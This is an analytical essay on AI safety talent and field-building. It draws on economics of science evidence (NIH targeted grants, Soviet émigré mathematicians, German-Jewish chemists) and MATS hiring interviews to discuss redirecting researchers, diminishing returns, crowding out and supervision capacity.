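In 2024, people in the field argued again about why interpretability had grown so much. One thought that companies favoured it because it would help them build more capable models. Others thought newcomers chose it for simpler reasons. Interpretability projects have clear limits and give quick results, while work on some problems that might matter more is, as one person put it, "utterly soul grinding". Interpretability is also easier to explain to an academic who has never thought about AI taking over the world. And newcomers learn ordinary machine-learning engineering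 skills, which can lead to a well-paid job if a career in safety doesn't work out.

These were impressions rather than survey results, and one participant asked whether the last explanation reversed cause and effect, since people who already like machine learning may be drawn to interpretability. If newcomers choose interpretability because they want well-defined projects, experienced researchers can define some in other directions. If they choose it to learn skills that employers value, those skills must be general enough to use in other jobs, so someone who can move from interpretability to commercial engineering can presumably move to evaluations or control as well.

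The same skills make it easier to leave AI safety altogether. An engineer who stays in the field because of interpretability may join a company's product team if that work is discouraged. Potts calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas and wants it to diversify away from AI safety, so he would presumably not switch to safety evaluations if interest in interpretability as safety work disappeared.

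Charbel-Raphaël agreed that interpretability was very successful at recruiting technical people, but thought most of them should then do something else unless they were unusually well suited to it. A training programme could use interpretability to attract people, then show them other directions before they specialise. This would keep many people who would leave AI safety if they were bluntly discouraged from working on interpretability.

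However, even people at the start of their careers may not be able to change direction freely. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programmes who want to change discipline are at a disadvantage. This disadvantage was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation letter from someone who published in the new discipline, although the paper describes this evidence as only suggestive. Among those who enrolled, students who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

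Those applicants were moving between academic disciplines, which is a bigger step than choosing evaluations over interpretability after a course in machine learning. Their situation is closer to that of a physicist who wants to work on AI policy. The result about letters is encouraging for her because it suggests that a mentor in the new subject can remove much of the barrier to entry, though perhaps not the later difficulties.

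### How much it costs to change a scientist's topic

Economists have estimated what it takes to move established scientists to new topics, though in biomedicine rather than AI. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which lets scientists propose almost any project but also invites applications on narrow topics. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), an account for general readers, gives brain tumours in children as an example and says that the NIH sets aside roughly $2–3 million for each such competition.

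These competitions reveal how scientists weigh money against familiarity. Some offer more money than others, and each is close to some scientists' earlier work and far from that of others. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, a set of teaching slides, writes the probability that a scientist applies as, in slightly simpler notation,

P(apply) = α + σS + φM + δN,

where S is the similarity between the competition's topic and the scientist's earlier work, M is the money on offer and N is the number of rivals the scientist expects. Myers first estimates N by predicting from S and M how likely every other scientist is to apply. Without this step, scientists would look less interested in money than they are, because large sums attract rivals and the prospect of rivals puts people off.

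Myers then compares σ with φ to calculate how much extra money makes a scientist as likely to enter a competition on a less familiar topic as one on a familiar topic.

Scientists would change what they study by 30 per cent only if they expected to receive roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. Myers puts the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10 per cent more money changes what a scientist studies by about 1 per cent, and a 30 per cent change requires 300 per cent more money, or four times the original sum. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft, which also gives a fourfold increase, or an extra $1 million a year, for a change of one standard deviation. The draft called that change "qualitatively small". The published abstract omits both figures and says only that the switching costs are large.

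Most applicants stay close to their earlier work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the boost to a scientist's chance of applying is roughly 100 times larger if their earlier work is in the top percentile of similarity to the topic than if it is at the 80th. A funder who announces a new topic will therefore hear mainly from people already close to it.

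These sums are research grants large enough to make the change attractive, not the cost of retraining someone. According to the published abstract, the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for them. In the slides, Myers adds that targeted grants lead to at least as many publications in total as open ones, though only at the scale the NIH used them at the time. Redirecting scientists can therefore be expensive for the funder without reducing how much science gets done.

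Myers also checked whether the winners changed what they studied. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the competition's topic.

Myers's accounts differ on whether this lasts. In 2019, he wrote that both effects faded after four to five years, so a lasting change might take much larger sums. In his 2024 slides, he answers "yes" to whether redirections persist. These accounts might be compatible if he meant different lengths of time, but he doesn't explain the answer in the slides. If the change is temporary, a funder who wants more work on a neglected direction has to keep paying for it.

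The $4 million figure doesn't apply directly to AI safety. Many biomedical scientists have trained for years in a narrow specialism, while an interpretability researcher who moves to evaluations can use the same programming skills and often work on the same models. That move may cost much less, though a move into law or diplomacy may not. The estimate also comes from scientists who had published enough for Myers to compare their new topics with their earlier work, so it is weak evidence about newcomers who haven't chosen a direction.

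### How often researchers change course

Machine learning is a closer comparison, because its researchers had to decide what to do when deep learning displaced older methods. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) compares researchers' work during this shift with what they had done before. For most researchers, 25 to 50 per cent of their work overlapped with their earlier work, which suggests they moved a good deal. Those who stuck rigidly to their old subjects kept up their output, but their work tended to be less influential. Previously successful scientists and large, long-standing teams adapted more slowly because they were still doing well with their existing lines of research.

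This doesn't show that moving made anyone more influential. The paper notes that those who moved furthest may have had the most to gain, perhaps because their skills suited deep learning. People with other skills might have done worse by following them. Partial change was common but had no obvious benefit, since researchers in the middle band produced less than the average for the field.

Scientists who change subject usually do it gradually. Lab Manager's *Advancing the Science of Science* describes an analysis of publication records spanning scientists' whole careers. Most scientists' interests stayed very similar, and a new topic usually kept more elements of the old one than it replaced. In AI safety, a researcher might move from interpretability to evaluations in small steps, first using interpretability tools to check an evaluation and later working on evaluations full time.

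Job security may make such steps easier. *Off the beaten path* cites earlier research in which scientists with tenure were more likely to diversify, possibly because a failed project no longer threatened their jobs. A researcher on a one-year grant who needs results for the next application has good reason to stay with a familiar method. A funder could make it easier to change direction by offering longer grants, even without paying more per year. Few funders pay for the change itself, and Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let a scientist change their laboratory's focus.

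A field can also change what it works on even if few people are willing to move. In 2020, scientists whose earlier work was most relevant to COVID-19 had a 50.1 per cent chance of writing at least one paper on it, nearly eight times the average. But 87.1 per cent of the scientists who published that year had no earlier papers in the relevant literature. In a group that large, even a low rate of switching could supply many researchers. A neglected direction in AI safety may therefore grow faster by recruiting a few people from each of many outside fields than by trying to convert specialists in interpretability.

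### When a whole team changes direction

An organisation can change direction by hiring new people, even if none of its existing researchers change theirs. Redwood Research and Conjecture had partly moved away from interpretability by August 2023, according to Charbel-Raphaël. He guessed that Redwood had found other methods better for reaching its goals, but he didn't say what either organisation had lost by changing. He also said that new interpretability teams had started at Apollo, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the direction could grow even as some organisations moved away from it.

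The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from agent foundations into advocacy, but an organization's change of direction can be weak evidence about whether individual researchers can move. Its advocacy team is half the size of the old research team, so at least half of the research effort did not carry over. The other half may not have either, since the advocates could be new hires. Measuring what researchers lose by moving would require following the same people and comparing their work before and after.

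A team can also keep its methods and change what it uses them for. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues respond to worries that much interpretability research has had little practical effect. They propose judging the research by whether its findings help people make concrete decisions outside interpretability. A researcher who adopts this standard can still use most of what they know, so the change should take less effort than moving to another direction.

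*The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that a change of this kind can combine the disadvantages of both approaches. A team that keeps interpretability's slower methods may lose to simpler techniques when managers judge it by practical results, and those managers may stop the slower work that could have led to real understanding. The essay argues this point without measuring any team's output. If it is right, a team might do better to commit to one aim, even if its researchers could easily work on both.

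## How much does each additional researcher add?

In the earlier worked example, every newcomer produced as much as the specialists already there, however many people joined. In a real field, a newcomer may add less, either by repeating what someone else has just done or by taking a job that another person would have had. Economists have a standard formula for how the number of researchers affects output, and two waves of emigrant scientists show what happened when real fields suddenly gained people.

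### The knowledge production function

Economists who study growth often describe the rate at which researchers produce new ideas as

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas already known and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects new work. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help with later ones. With φ = 0.5, for instance, doubling the stock of ideas raises output by 41 per cent. If φ is negative, people have already found the easy ideas and each new one takes more work.

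The exponent λ (lambda) measures how research output changes with the number of researchers when everything else stays the same. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If λ is 0.75, they produce 2^0.75, or about 1.68, times as much.

The usual reason for putting λ below 1 is duplicated work. Suppose a field has ten open problems, and each researcher picks one at random and solves it within the year. Ten researchers will solve 6.5 different problems on average, because some will pick the same one. Twenty researchers will solve 8.8, only 35 per cent more. But if there are a hundred open problems, going from ten researchers to twenty raises the number solved from 9.6 to 18.2, an increase of 90 per cent. Real researchers talk to each other and avoid some of these clashes, although they also crowd onto fashionable problems. A duplicated result also has some value, since it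 confirms the first one.

So λ depends on how many worthwhile problems are available. If the number of problems doubles along with the number of researchers, twenty people choosing among twenty problems solve 12.8, nearly twice as many as before. Newcomers who bring their own problems duplicate very little work.

Under the formula, an additional researcher adds λ times the average output per researcher. If λ is 0.75 and 100 people produce 100 ideas a year, one more person adds about 0.75 ideas a year. The AI safety headcount described earlier was 2.75 times as large in 2025 as in 2022. With λ at 0.75 and nothing else changed, the field's output would have been only 2.1 times as large. One more researcher would have added 78 per cent as much in 2025 as in 2022, a decline that is hardly a reason to stop recruiting.

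Diminishing returns matter more for the choice between directions. Suppose two directions are identical except that one has ten times as many people. Another researcher adds 1.8 times as many ideas in the small direction as in the large one if λ is 0.75, and 3.2 times as many if λ is 0.5. Someone who recommends the crowded direction therefore has to believe its ideas are worth at least that many times as much.

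The 0.75 here is an illustrative assumption, and λ is hard to measure. Researchers tend to join a field when discoveries have become easier or new money has arrived, so a rise in output can have several causes at once. The formula itself may also be wrong. The economist Charles Jones wrote in 2005 that modelling ideas with a stable formula of this kind was elegant, but "at this point we have little reason to believe that it is correct". Borjas and Doran quote this warning in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) before describing what happened when one field gained hundreds of experts within a few years.

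### Steps that have to come in order

Extra people also help less when one step can't start until another has finished. Suppose a project would take one researcher ten months. Two of those months are steps that have to happen in order, such as running an experiment, reading the result and designing the next one. The other eight months are work that any number of people can share. Ten researchers would then need 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 months, about 3.6 times as fast as one person. A thousand researchers would still need slightly more than two months, so no number of people can make the project more than five times as fast.

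If a share s of a project has to be done sequentially, N people finish the project 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one person. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors. It overestimates the speedup for people because it leaves out the time it takes to divide the work.

| Number of researchers | Output if λ = 0.75 | Output if λ = 0.5 | Speed if a fifth of the work is sequential |
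|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.68 | 1.41 | 1.67 |
| 5 times | 3.34 | 2.24 | 2.78 |
| 10 times | 5.62 | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| 100 times | 31.6 | 10.0 | 4.81 |

When the number of researchers doubles, duplicated work with λ at 0.75 and a sequential share of one fifth have almost the same effect. Their effects differ greatly for large increases, because duplication reduces the gain from each newcomer, while sequential steps limit the total gain. How a field responded to a small expansion therefore reveals little about how it would respond to a very large one.

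The ceiling applies to a single project. A field with a hundred unrelated projects can staff all of them at once, and its total output keeps growing as people join. The sequential share of the work probably differs a lot between research directions. Fifty people can test fifty models for dangerous capabilities at the same time, but they can't easily share a proof in which each step depends on the one before. The ceiling matters most when researchers need a particular answer by a certain date, such as before a company releases a more capable model, because doubling their number doesn't shorten the steps that have to happen in order.

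### Soviet mathematicians in America

Neither calculation covers *crowding out*, which happens when new researchers reduce the output or opportunities of existing ones. The ideal way to measure it would be to add experts to randomly chosen fields and compare the people already there with those in other fields. The collapse of the Soviet Union came fairly close to this experiment.

For decades, the Soviet government restricted its mathematicians' travel and foreign publications and opened the letters they sent abroad, so Soviet and American mathematics developed separately. Between 1984 and 1989, Americans published about three times as many papers overall, but Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one. They wrote only 0.06 statistics papers for every American one. Few people expected the Soviet system to collapse, so Americans had not chosen their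 fields with Soviet colleagues or competitors in mind.

Borjas and Doran count 1,051 Soviet mathematicians who emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. The émigrés were few compared with the 29,392 American mathematicians in the study, but they were unusually productive, publishing an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans. Their share of American papers rose to about 12 per cent in the ten most Soviet fields and stayed below 4 per cent in the ten most American ones.

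Some Americans gained from this at once. Persi Diaconis, then at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A Soviet visitor helped him. American mathematicians also began to cite Soviet papers much more often, including papers written before the collapse.

To find the net effect, Borjas and Doran measured how closely the fields of each American's pre-1990 papers matched the Soviet mix. They then compared how output changed after 1992 for Americans with high and low overlap, allowing for lasting differences between individuals and for changes that affected everyone in a given year.

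American mathematicians' output fell where their fields overlapped with Soviet ones. On one measure of overlap, a mathematician whose fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly lost 0.13 papers a year relative to one whose fields had no correlation with it. That is 2.2 papers over 17 years, a third of what the average American published in that time. But the highest correlation among the ten Americans with the most publications was 0.63, and the average among doctoral supervisors was only 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers over the same period. A second measure implies much larger losses, and a third shows a small fall that could be chance, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

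The quarter of American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with the émigrés' also wrote nearly a fifth fewer papers among the most cited tenth. Those who wrote papers with an émigré avoided this decline but did not gain on average. They may have been stronger mathematicians to begin with, so the joint work may not have protected them.

A perfect overlap raised the chance that someone would stop publishing by about 50 per cent, and most of this effect came from mathematicians with less than ten years' experience. Young mathematicians were also about 10 percentage points more likely to leave a department if it hired an émigré, while their older colleagues were not. Those who moved usually went to less productive institutions.

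### Did American mathematics grow?

These losses have to be weighed against the émigrés' own papers. Borjas and Doran used two methods to estimate how many papers a year the Americans would have published if the émigrés had not come. The first extends the career patterns of 1970–1991 into 1992–1999. The second uses data up to 2008 and removes the estimated effect of overlap with Soviet fields.

| Papers per year | Expected, 1992–1999 | Actual, 1992–1999 | Expected, 1992–2008 | Actual, 1992–2008 |
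|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 | 3,880 | 3,351 |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | 2,910 | 3,013 |
| Americans with least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 | 757 | 1,035 |
| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 | 7,548 | 7,399 |
| Émigrés | – | 371 | – | 432 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,246 | 7,548 | 7,831 |

Borjas and Doran conclude that the Americans' total output shrank, that the émigrés filled the gap, and that there is no evidence of a much larger "mathematics pie". The first method supports all three conclusions. The Americans published 607 fewer papers a year than predicted, too large a shortfall to attribute to chance, and the émigrés made up 371 of them.

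The second method is less conclusive. The Americans' shortfall is 149 papers, with a standard error of 167, so it could easily be zero. The total is 284 papers, or 3.8 per cent, above the prediction, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.6 to +8.1 per cent. That interval includes both no growth and the 5.7 per cent increase that would have occurred if the émigrés had displaced nobody.

We can't determine λ from these results either. The émigrés increased the American mathematical workforce by 3.4 per cent, measured by their earlier papers. If λ were 0.75, output should have risen by 2.5 per cent. That fits the second method's results but is above the first method's interval, which ends at about +1.4 per cent.

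Both methods have weaknesses. The first counts the effects of anything else that changed in the 1990s, including a slight fall in federal funding for mathematics research, as effects of the influx. The second excludes any loss shared by all mathematicians, even if the influx caused it. Both also leave out people who began publishing after the influx, so neither covers all of American mathematics.

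Borjas and Doran looked at doctoral students separately. Students with a Soviet supervisor later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, but they made up only 3 per cent of students after 1992. Students whose American supervisors worked in Soviet-style fields did worse than before. Averaged over all students, the losses came to about 0.04 papers a year and the gains to less than 0.01, by a rough calculation. Students and supervisors choose each other, so these figures may partly reflect who worked with whom.

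The Soviet émigrés seem to have displaced Americans largely because the number of academic jobs did not keep up with their arrival. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time mathematicians with doctorates in departments that award PhDs rose only from 6,008 to 6,147, and it fell at the leading departments. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in America, and all of them refused.

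Journal space was limited as well. Borjas and Doran repeated the analysis for 26 countries and found larger losses both where more émigrés had settled and where mathematicians published mainly in international journals. A mathematician could therefore lose out to Soviet competitors even if none lived in the same country. The pattern is strongest among the ten countries with the most mathematicians and weaker across all 26.

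The losses were at least as large 10 to 15 years later on most of the measures, whereas they should have faded if resources had gradually caught up. Borjas and Doran suggest that mathematicians who stop publishing for a few years find it hard to start again.

### Where the Americans went

Existing researchers can respond to crowding by changing subject. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) followed American mathematicians from paper to paper and classed the ten fields with the most Soviet papers as Soviet-style. Before the Soviet Union collapsed, Americans who had started their careers in Soviet-style fields wrote 30 to 35 per cent of their later papers outside those fields. This share rose to about 50 per cent by 2005. Americans who had started in other fields wrote about a fifth of their papers in Soviet-style fields both before and after the collapse, so the new ideas attracted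 few of them. After allowing for individual differences and experience, the relative change was about 12 percentage points.

These moves could reveal losses that publication counts miss, because changing subject is hard. Someone who had chosen a Soviet-style field presumably expected to do better there than elsewhere. After the émigrés arrived, that person would leave only if the loss from competition exceeded any benefit from new ideas by more than the burden of moving.

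Switching fields seems to have become slower after the influx. Before it, mathematicians from Soviet-style fields took an average of 2.3 years to produce their first paper in another field. Afterwards they took 5.1 years. For those moving in the opposite direction, the average rose from 2.2 years to 3.4. Borjas and Doran think the longer delay may come from many people trying to leave the same fields at once. If so, estimates of switching time from quiet periods will be too low when many people are switching at once.

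New mathematicians also became less likely to start in the émigrés' fields. Among Americans who started publishing before 1992, 32 per cent began in a Soviet-style field, compared with 25 per cent of those who started later. The most prolific Americans mostly stayed in those fields, though, perhaps because they gained the most from their new colleagues.

However, the influx probably doesn't explain the whole change. Mathematicians in the rest of the world who had started in Soviet-style fields also moved away from them, by about 9 percentage points, compared with 12 in America. Some of them had émigré competitors too, but Soviet-style fields may also have become less attractive everywhere for other reasons. Borjas and Doran estimate that the influx accounts for about 7.5 of the 12 points, assuming everything else affected all countries equally.

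Another response was to work in larger teams. In *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016) found that the number of authors per paper grew more after 1990 in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest than in those where they had been weakest. They argue that one person could no longer master everything in the first group of subfields, so people with different knowledge had more reason to work together. An earlier version, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), also reports that mathematicians in these subfields began citing older Soviet work more.

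The growth in teams also occurred outside the United States and did not depend on how many Soviet scholars lived in a country, so competition for local jobs is an unlikely cause. This pattern also suggests that Americans in these fields published less partly because learning decades of unfamiliar mathematics takes time. In that case, they would have published fewer papers without anyone losing a job, and what they learned might be useful later.

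Larger teams also inflate the count of papers. Borjas and Doran had to give every author full credit for a joint paper, so one paper by two mathematicians counts twice. If teams grew most in the Soviet-style fields, the number of distinct papers there fell by more than their figures show.

### German-Jewish chemists and American patents

An earlier migration had a very different result. In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) traced 535 chemists who taught at German and Austrian universities. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, 26 of whom later worked in the United States.

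Moser and colleagues used American patents to measure the effect, since chemists patent many of their discoveries. They found 166 patent classes in which at least one of the 535 chemists held an American patent. Émigrés to the United States held patents in 60 of these classes. In the other 106, the only patent holders among the 535 were chemists who had not emigrated there. Moser and colleagues compared how many patents American inventors obtained in the two groups between 1920 and 1970. Because German chemists held patents in both groups, a general rise of interest in German chemistry should not affect the comparison.

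*German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (NBER, 2014) reports that after 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31 per cent more in the émigrés' patent classes than in the other classes. It remained high into the 1950s.

The émigrés might have chosen subjects that were already about to flourish in America, so Moser and colleagues made a second estimate using the subjects in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for American careers. This gave an even larger increase of 71 per cent. One explanation is that antisemitism had kept émigrés out of the most promising parts of American chemistry. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. The estimates shrink most when the calculation allows each patent class its own trend before 1933, so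 some of the growth may have begun before the émigrés came.

The gain came mainly from Americans who entered the émigrés' fields. Inventors already working there did not become more productive. Most of the entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes before, which Moser and colleagues take as a sign that American invention grew overall. But the classes cover only part of American technology, so an inventor who would otherwise have patented engines counts as a gain in this study, even though the country lost an engine patent. The émigrés' co-inventors, and the co-inventors of those co-inventors, also became more active in the same fields.

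### Why the two influxes differed

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because neither found that an influx made the average incumbent more productive. They differ sharply on young Americans, who entered the émigré chemists' fields but avoided the émigré mathematicians' fields.

Moser and colleagues suggest that mathematicians may have competed for journal space and other resources that were fixed in the short run. Borjas and Doran describe the same possibility with a simple model, which is, in slightly different letters,

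Y = I^e × K^α × L^(1 − α)

where Y is output, I is the stock of ideas, K is the stock of resources such as university posts and computers, and L is the number of researchers. The exponent e measures how much a larger stock of ideas helps everyone, and α measures how much output depends on resources. The model assumes that the stock of ideas grows in proportion to the number of researchers.

If the number of researchers rises by a small percentage m, the marginal value of a researcher changes by (e − α)m per cent when resources stay fixed, and by em per cent when resources grow at the same rate. For example, if e is 0.1 and α is 0.3, a 10 per cent rise in the number of researchers lowers each one's marginal value by 2 per cent with fixed resources and raises it by 1 per cent with growing resources. New researchers can therefore raise or lower the marginal value of those already in the field,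 depending on whether anyone funds new posts.

New resources don't remove the disadvantage of working where most of the newcomers go. Borjas and Doran extend the model to separate fields and find that the marginal value of a researcher in one field changes relative to another by

(θ − 1/σ) × (difference between the two fields' growth in numbers),

where θ measures how much new ideas help people within the same field and σ measures how easily one field's researchers can replace another's. If θ is 0.2 and σ is 2, people in a field that grows 10 percentage points faster fall 3 per cent behind. They may still gain in absolute terms when total resources grow, but they gain less than others do. That is enough to make some of them want to move.

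Mathematics after 1992 fits the case of fixed resources well. Chemistry fits the case where resources can grow less neatly, since academic jobs were scarce in the 1930s and many universities were reluctant to hire Jews. But patent offices do not limit how many patents they grant, and companies could pay chemists out of the profits from new products, so an American who took up an émigré's subject did not need a university post or space in a journal.

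The supply of problems may also have mattered. A new class of chemicals gives inventors many compounds to make and uses to test, so a few experts can create work for hundreds of others. The Soviet mathematicians also brought new methods, but they competed for posts with Americans already working in the same fields. The 26 chemists were probably too few to take many jobs, whereas the émigré mathematicians, though few in total, wrote about an eighth of the papers in the Soviet-style fields.

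Differences in method also explain part of the contrast. Moser and colleagues counted every American inventor, including newcomers, while the totals for mathematics cover only the émigrés and the Americans who were there before them. Patents also differ from papers in that a company may file several on one discovery, so a 31 per cent rise in patents need not mean 31 per cent more knowledge.

### Which case AI safety resembles

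AI safety as a whole looks more like chemistry. The number of jobs in the field and the number of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences have both grown quickly, so neither has been fixed. If safety papers displace others at those conferences, they mostly displace papers on other machine-learning topics. Each new AI model also brings new behaviour for researchers to explain and new safeguards for them to test. λ for the whole field could therefore be fairly close to 1.

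Parts of the field look more like mathematics. A company's safety team may have a fixed number of positions, as DeepMind's reportedly did, and well-defined problems may be scarcer than problems in general. If the newcomers who choose interpretability for its clear projects all pick the same few, they will duplicate each other's work while harder questions go unstudied.

Most people who enter AI safety through training programmes are at the start of their careers, unlike both groups of émigrés, who were experienced scientists with established methods. These newcomers are unlikely to push out senior researchers, but they can easily crowd out one another. They also bring fewer new research problems than the Soviet mathematicians or the German chemists did, although a physicist or an experienced security engineer may bring some.

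AI safety's resources could also stop growing. American mathematics suffered because the number of experts rose suddenly while the number of jobs stayed nearly constant. The same could happen in AI safety if donors or companies cut their spending while training programmes kept producing graduates. The evidence from mathematics suggests that the youngest researchers would lose most and that some would not return when hiring recovered.

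Researchers could test for crowding out in AI safety by copying the design used for mathematics. They could take everyone who was publishing on safety in 2022, measure how many newcomers later joined each person's research direction, and compare how the established researchers' output changed. If output fell in the crowded directions, that would suggest competition. To tell whether the field had gained overall, they would also have to count the newcomers' work and estimate what the newcomers would have done elsewhere.

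## Can the field train and supervise the people who want to join?

New researchers usually need someone experienced to suggest a problem, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and tell them when to give up. *Supervision capacity* is the number of newcomers that a field's experienced researchers can guide well. Every research direction needs it, and funding can't increase it quickly because the people who could supervise are busy with their own research.

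Newcomers may therefore reduce a field's output before they raise it. Suppose a senior researcher who produces one unit a year takes on three juniors, and each uses 15 per cent of her time. The juniors produce nothing in their first year, 0.3 units each in their second and 0.6 each in their third. Compared with her working alone, the group produces 0.45 units less in the first year, 0.45 more in the second and 1.35 more in the third, so the field breaks even after two years. If the juniors leave after one year, the field has lost almost half a year of her work. She can't make up for this by taking on more juniors, since seven would need more time than she has.

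Supervisors are partly specialised, and an expert on treaties is little help to someone debugging code. But the most experienced people also hire staff, assess grant applications and mentor in programmes that cover several research directions, so spending more time on one direction leaves them less for the others.

### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders on behalf of MATS, the mentoring programme. They described a shortage of senior people who could supervise. Even where there was money to hire, a senior researcher could guide only a few juniors before the guidance got worse.

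Employers therefore look for people who can choose their own problems and contribute at once. A CV is poor evidence of that, and employers with no supervision to spare can't risk a bad hire, so they care most about whether a candidate has worked with someone they already trust. They discount ordinary academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Newcomers find it hard to break in because they need a known researcher's recommendation and can earn one only by using some of that researcher's time.

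Employers disagreed about how long trial periods should be. Some found three-month fellowship projects too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Shorter trials might help employers choose whom to supervise, but they wouldn't increase the number of supervisors.

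Supervision was not the limit everywhere. Some large organisations had the capacity to take on new colleagues but couldn't get the positions approved.

The interviewees expected AI tools to make seniority matter more. Experienced engineers notice and fix badly designed code written by AI systems, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people who can pick problems and direct AI systems. This could ease the shortage for a while, because a senior researcher who hands routine work to an AI system doesn't have to train anyone to do it. But many of today's senior researchers developed their judgement by running a lot of experiments. If nobody pays juniors to do that, fewer of them will become supervisors.

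Teichman calls the study a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative survey, and he interviewed fewer people about governance than about technical work. MATS chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field. Employers and funders also can't know how well the people they rejected would have done. MATS has an interest in the results, since employers who rely on fellowships and trusted mentors' references need programmes like MATS. But that interest hardly explains the main finding, because a programme that trains juniors would presumably prefer to hear that employers can absorb all of them.

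### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

About eighteen months earlier, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024) drew on 31 interviews for MATS and sorted people into three types. The types are rough, and experienced researchers often fit more than one.

| Type | What they do best | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Run experiments quickly and learn from the results | First choice of company safety teams, very small organisations and funders of independent research | Still strong, but employers expect AI tools to take over much of the work |
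| Connector | Link theory to experiments and start new research agendas | Low, except for people with a strong record | Most technical organisations expect it to rise within two years |
| Amplifier | Manage people and projects, and communicate | First choice of organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing, especially in governance |

The size of an organisation explains some of these differences. A group of five can usually manage itself, but the need for Amplifiers became strong at around 20 people. As organisations grow, the shortage can shift from researchers to managers even if their research priorities stay the same. A reader of *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* also doubted that all company teams needed Iterators most, pointing out that in April 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team had called management its most important role to fill.

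Demand for researchers also differs from the value of adding one more. The 2024 report used "talent needs" to mean openings and funding, and described these without endorsing them, according to its authors' comments in discussion. Most small organisations exist to pursue one Connector's idea and have no opening for a second Connector, but this lack of openings doesn't show that another good idea would be worth little to the field.

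The change in demand for Connectors is a forecast, and there is little evidence on how reliable such forecasts are. In 2024, interviewees' predictions about future needs did not consistently agree. When a reader asked how well the report on those interviews had held up, Teichman said MATS had not formally checked, although he thought the three types were still useful.

### Thousands of fellows and empty places

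Meanwhile, many junior people are preparing to join the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, forecasts that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (2026) gives the same range and explains that it is a projection for 20 programmes, based on public and private information and extrapolated from actual figures that end in late 2024. The two forecasts probably rest on the same analysis, so they don't confirm each other.

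Even the lower figure is nearly twice the field's 2025 headcount of 1,100 FTEs. But it counts fellowship places rather than people, and some people take more than one. Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 fellows from nine programmes and found that 11.1 per cent had gone on to another fellowship.

Many of the programmes accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to the review, whose author was still preparing the underlying research for publication. Pivotal, one of the fellowships, says it typically accepts around 3 per cent and that similar programmes accept 1 to 5 per cent. MATS made offers to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, or 5.5 per cent. These rates make entry look harder than it is, because people can apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3 per cent chance at each of ten fellowships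 would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one offer. Real chances aren't independent, because strong candidates tend to get several offers and weak candidates none.

Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. If mentors' time were the only limit, programmes with so many applicants would fill every place. Perhaps few applicants are good enough, or programmes fail to recognise those who are. According to the review, staff who receive thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, and even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. The review suggests that programmes tell rejected candidates if they met the standard and, with their permission, pass their details to similar programmes.

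Employers show a similar pattern. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with organisation leaders and people who help match candidates with jobs. One organisation received 670 applications for one position. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready for the next stage, yet posts stayed empty for months. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

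Caution in hiring can make sense when a bad hire would take up a year of a supervisor's time. But some applicants with impressive CVs did badly in work trials, while one with a less obviously relevant background excelled. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to assess values but tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as asking which events a candidate had attended. Such questions could exclude the experienced outsiders who need the least supervision. Most people in the sample were struggling to enter the field, so it can't show how often this happens.

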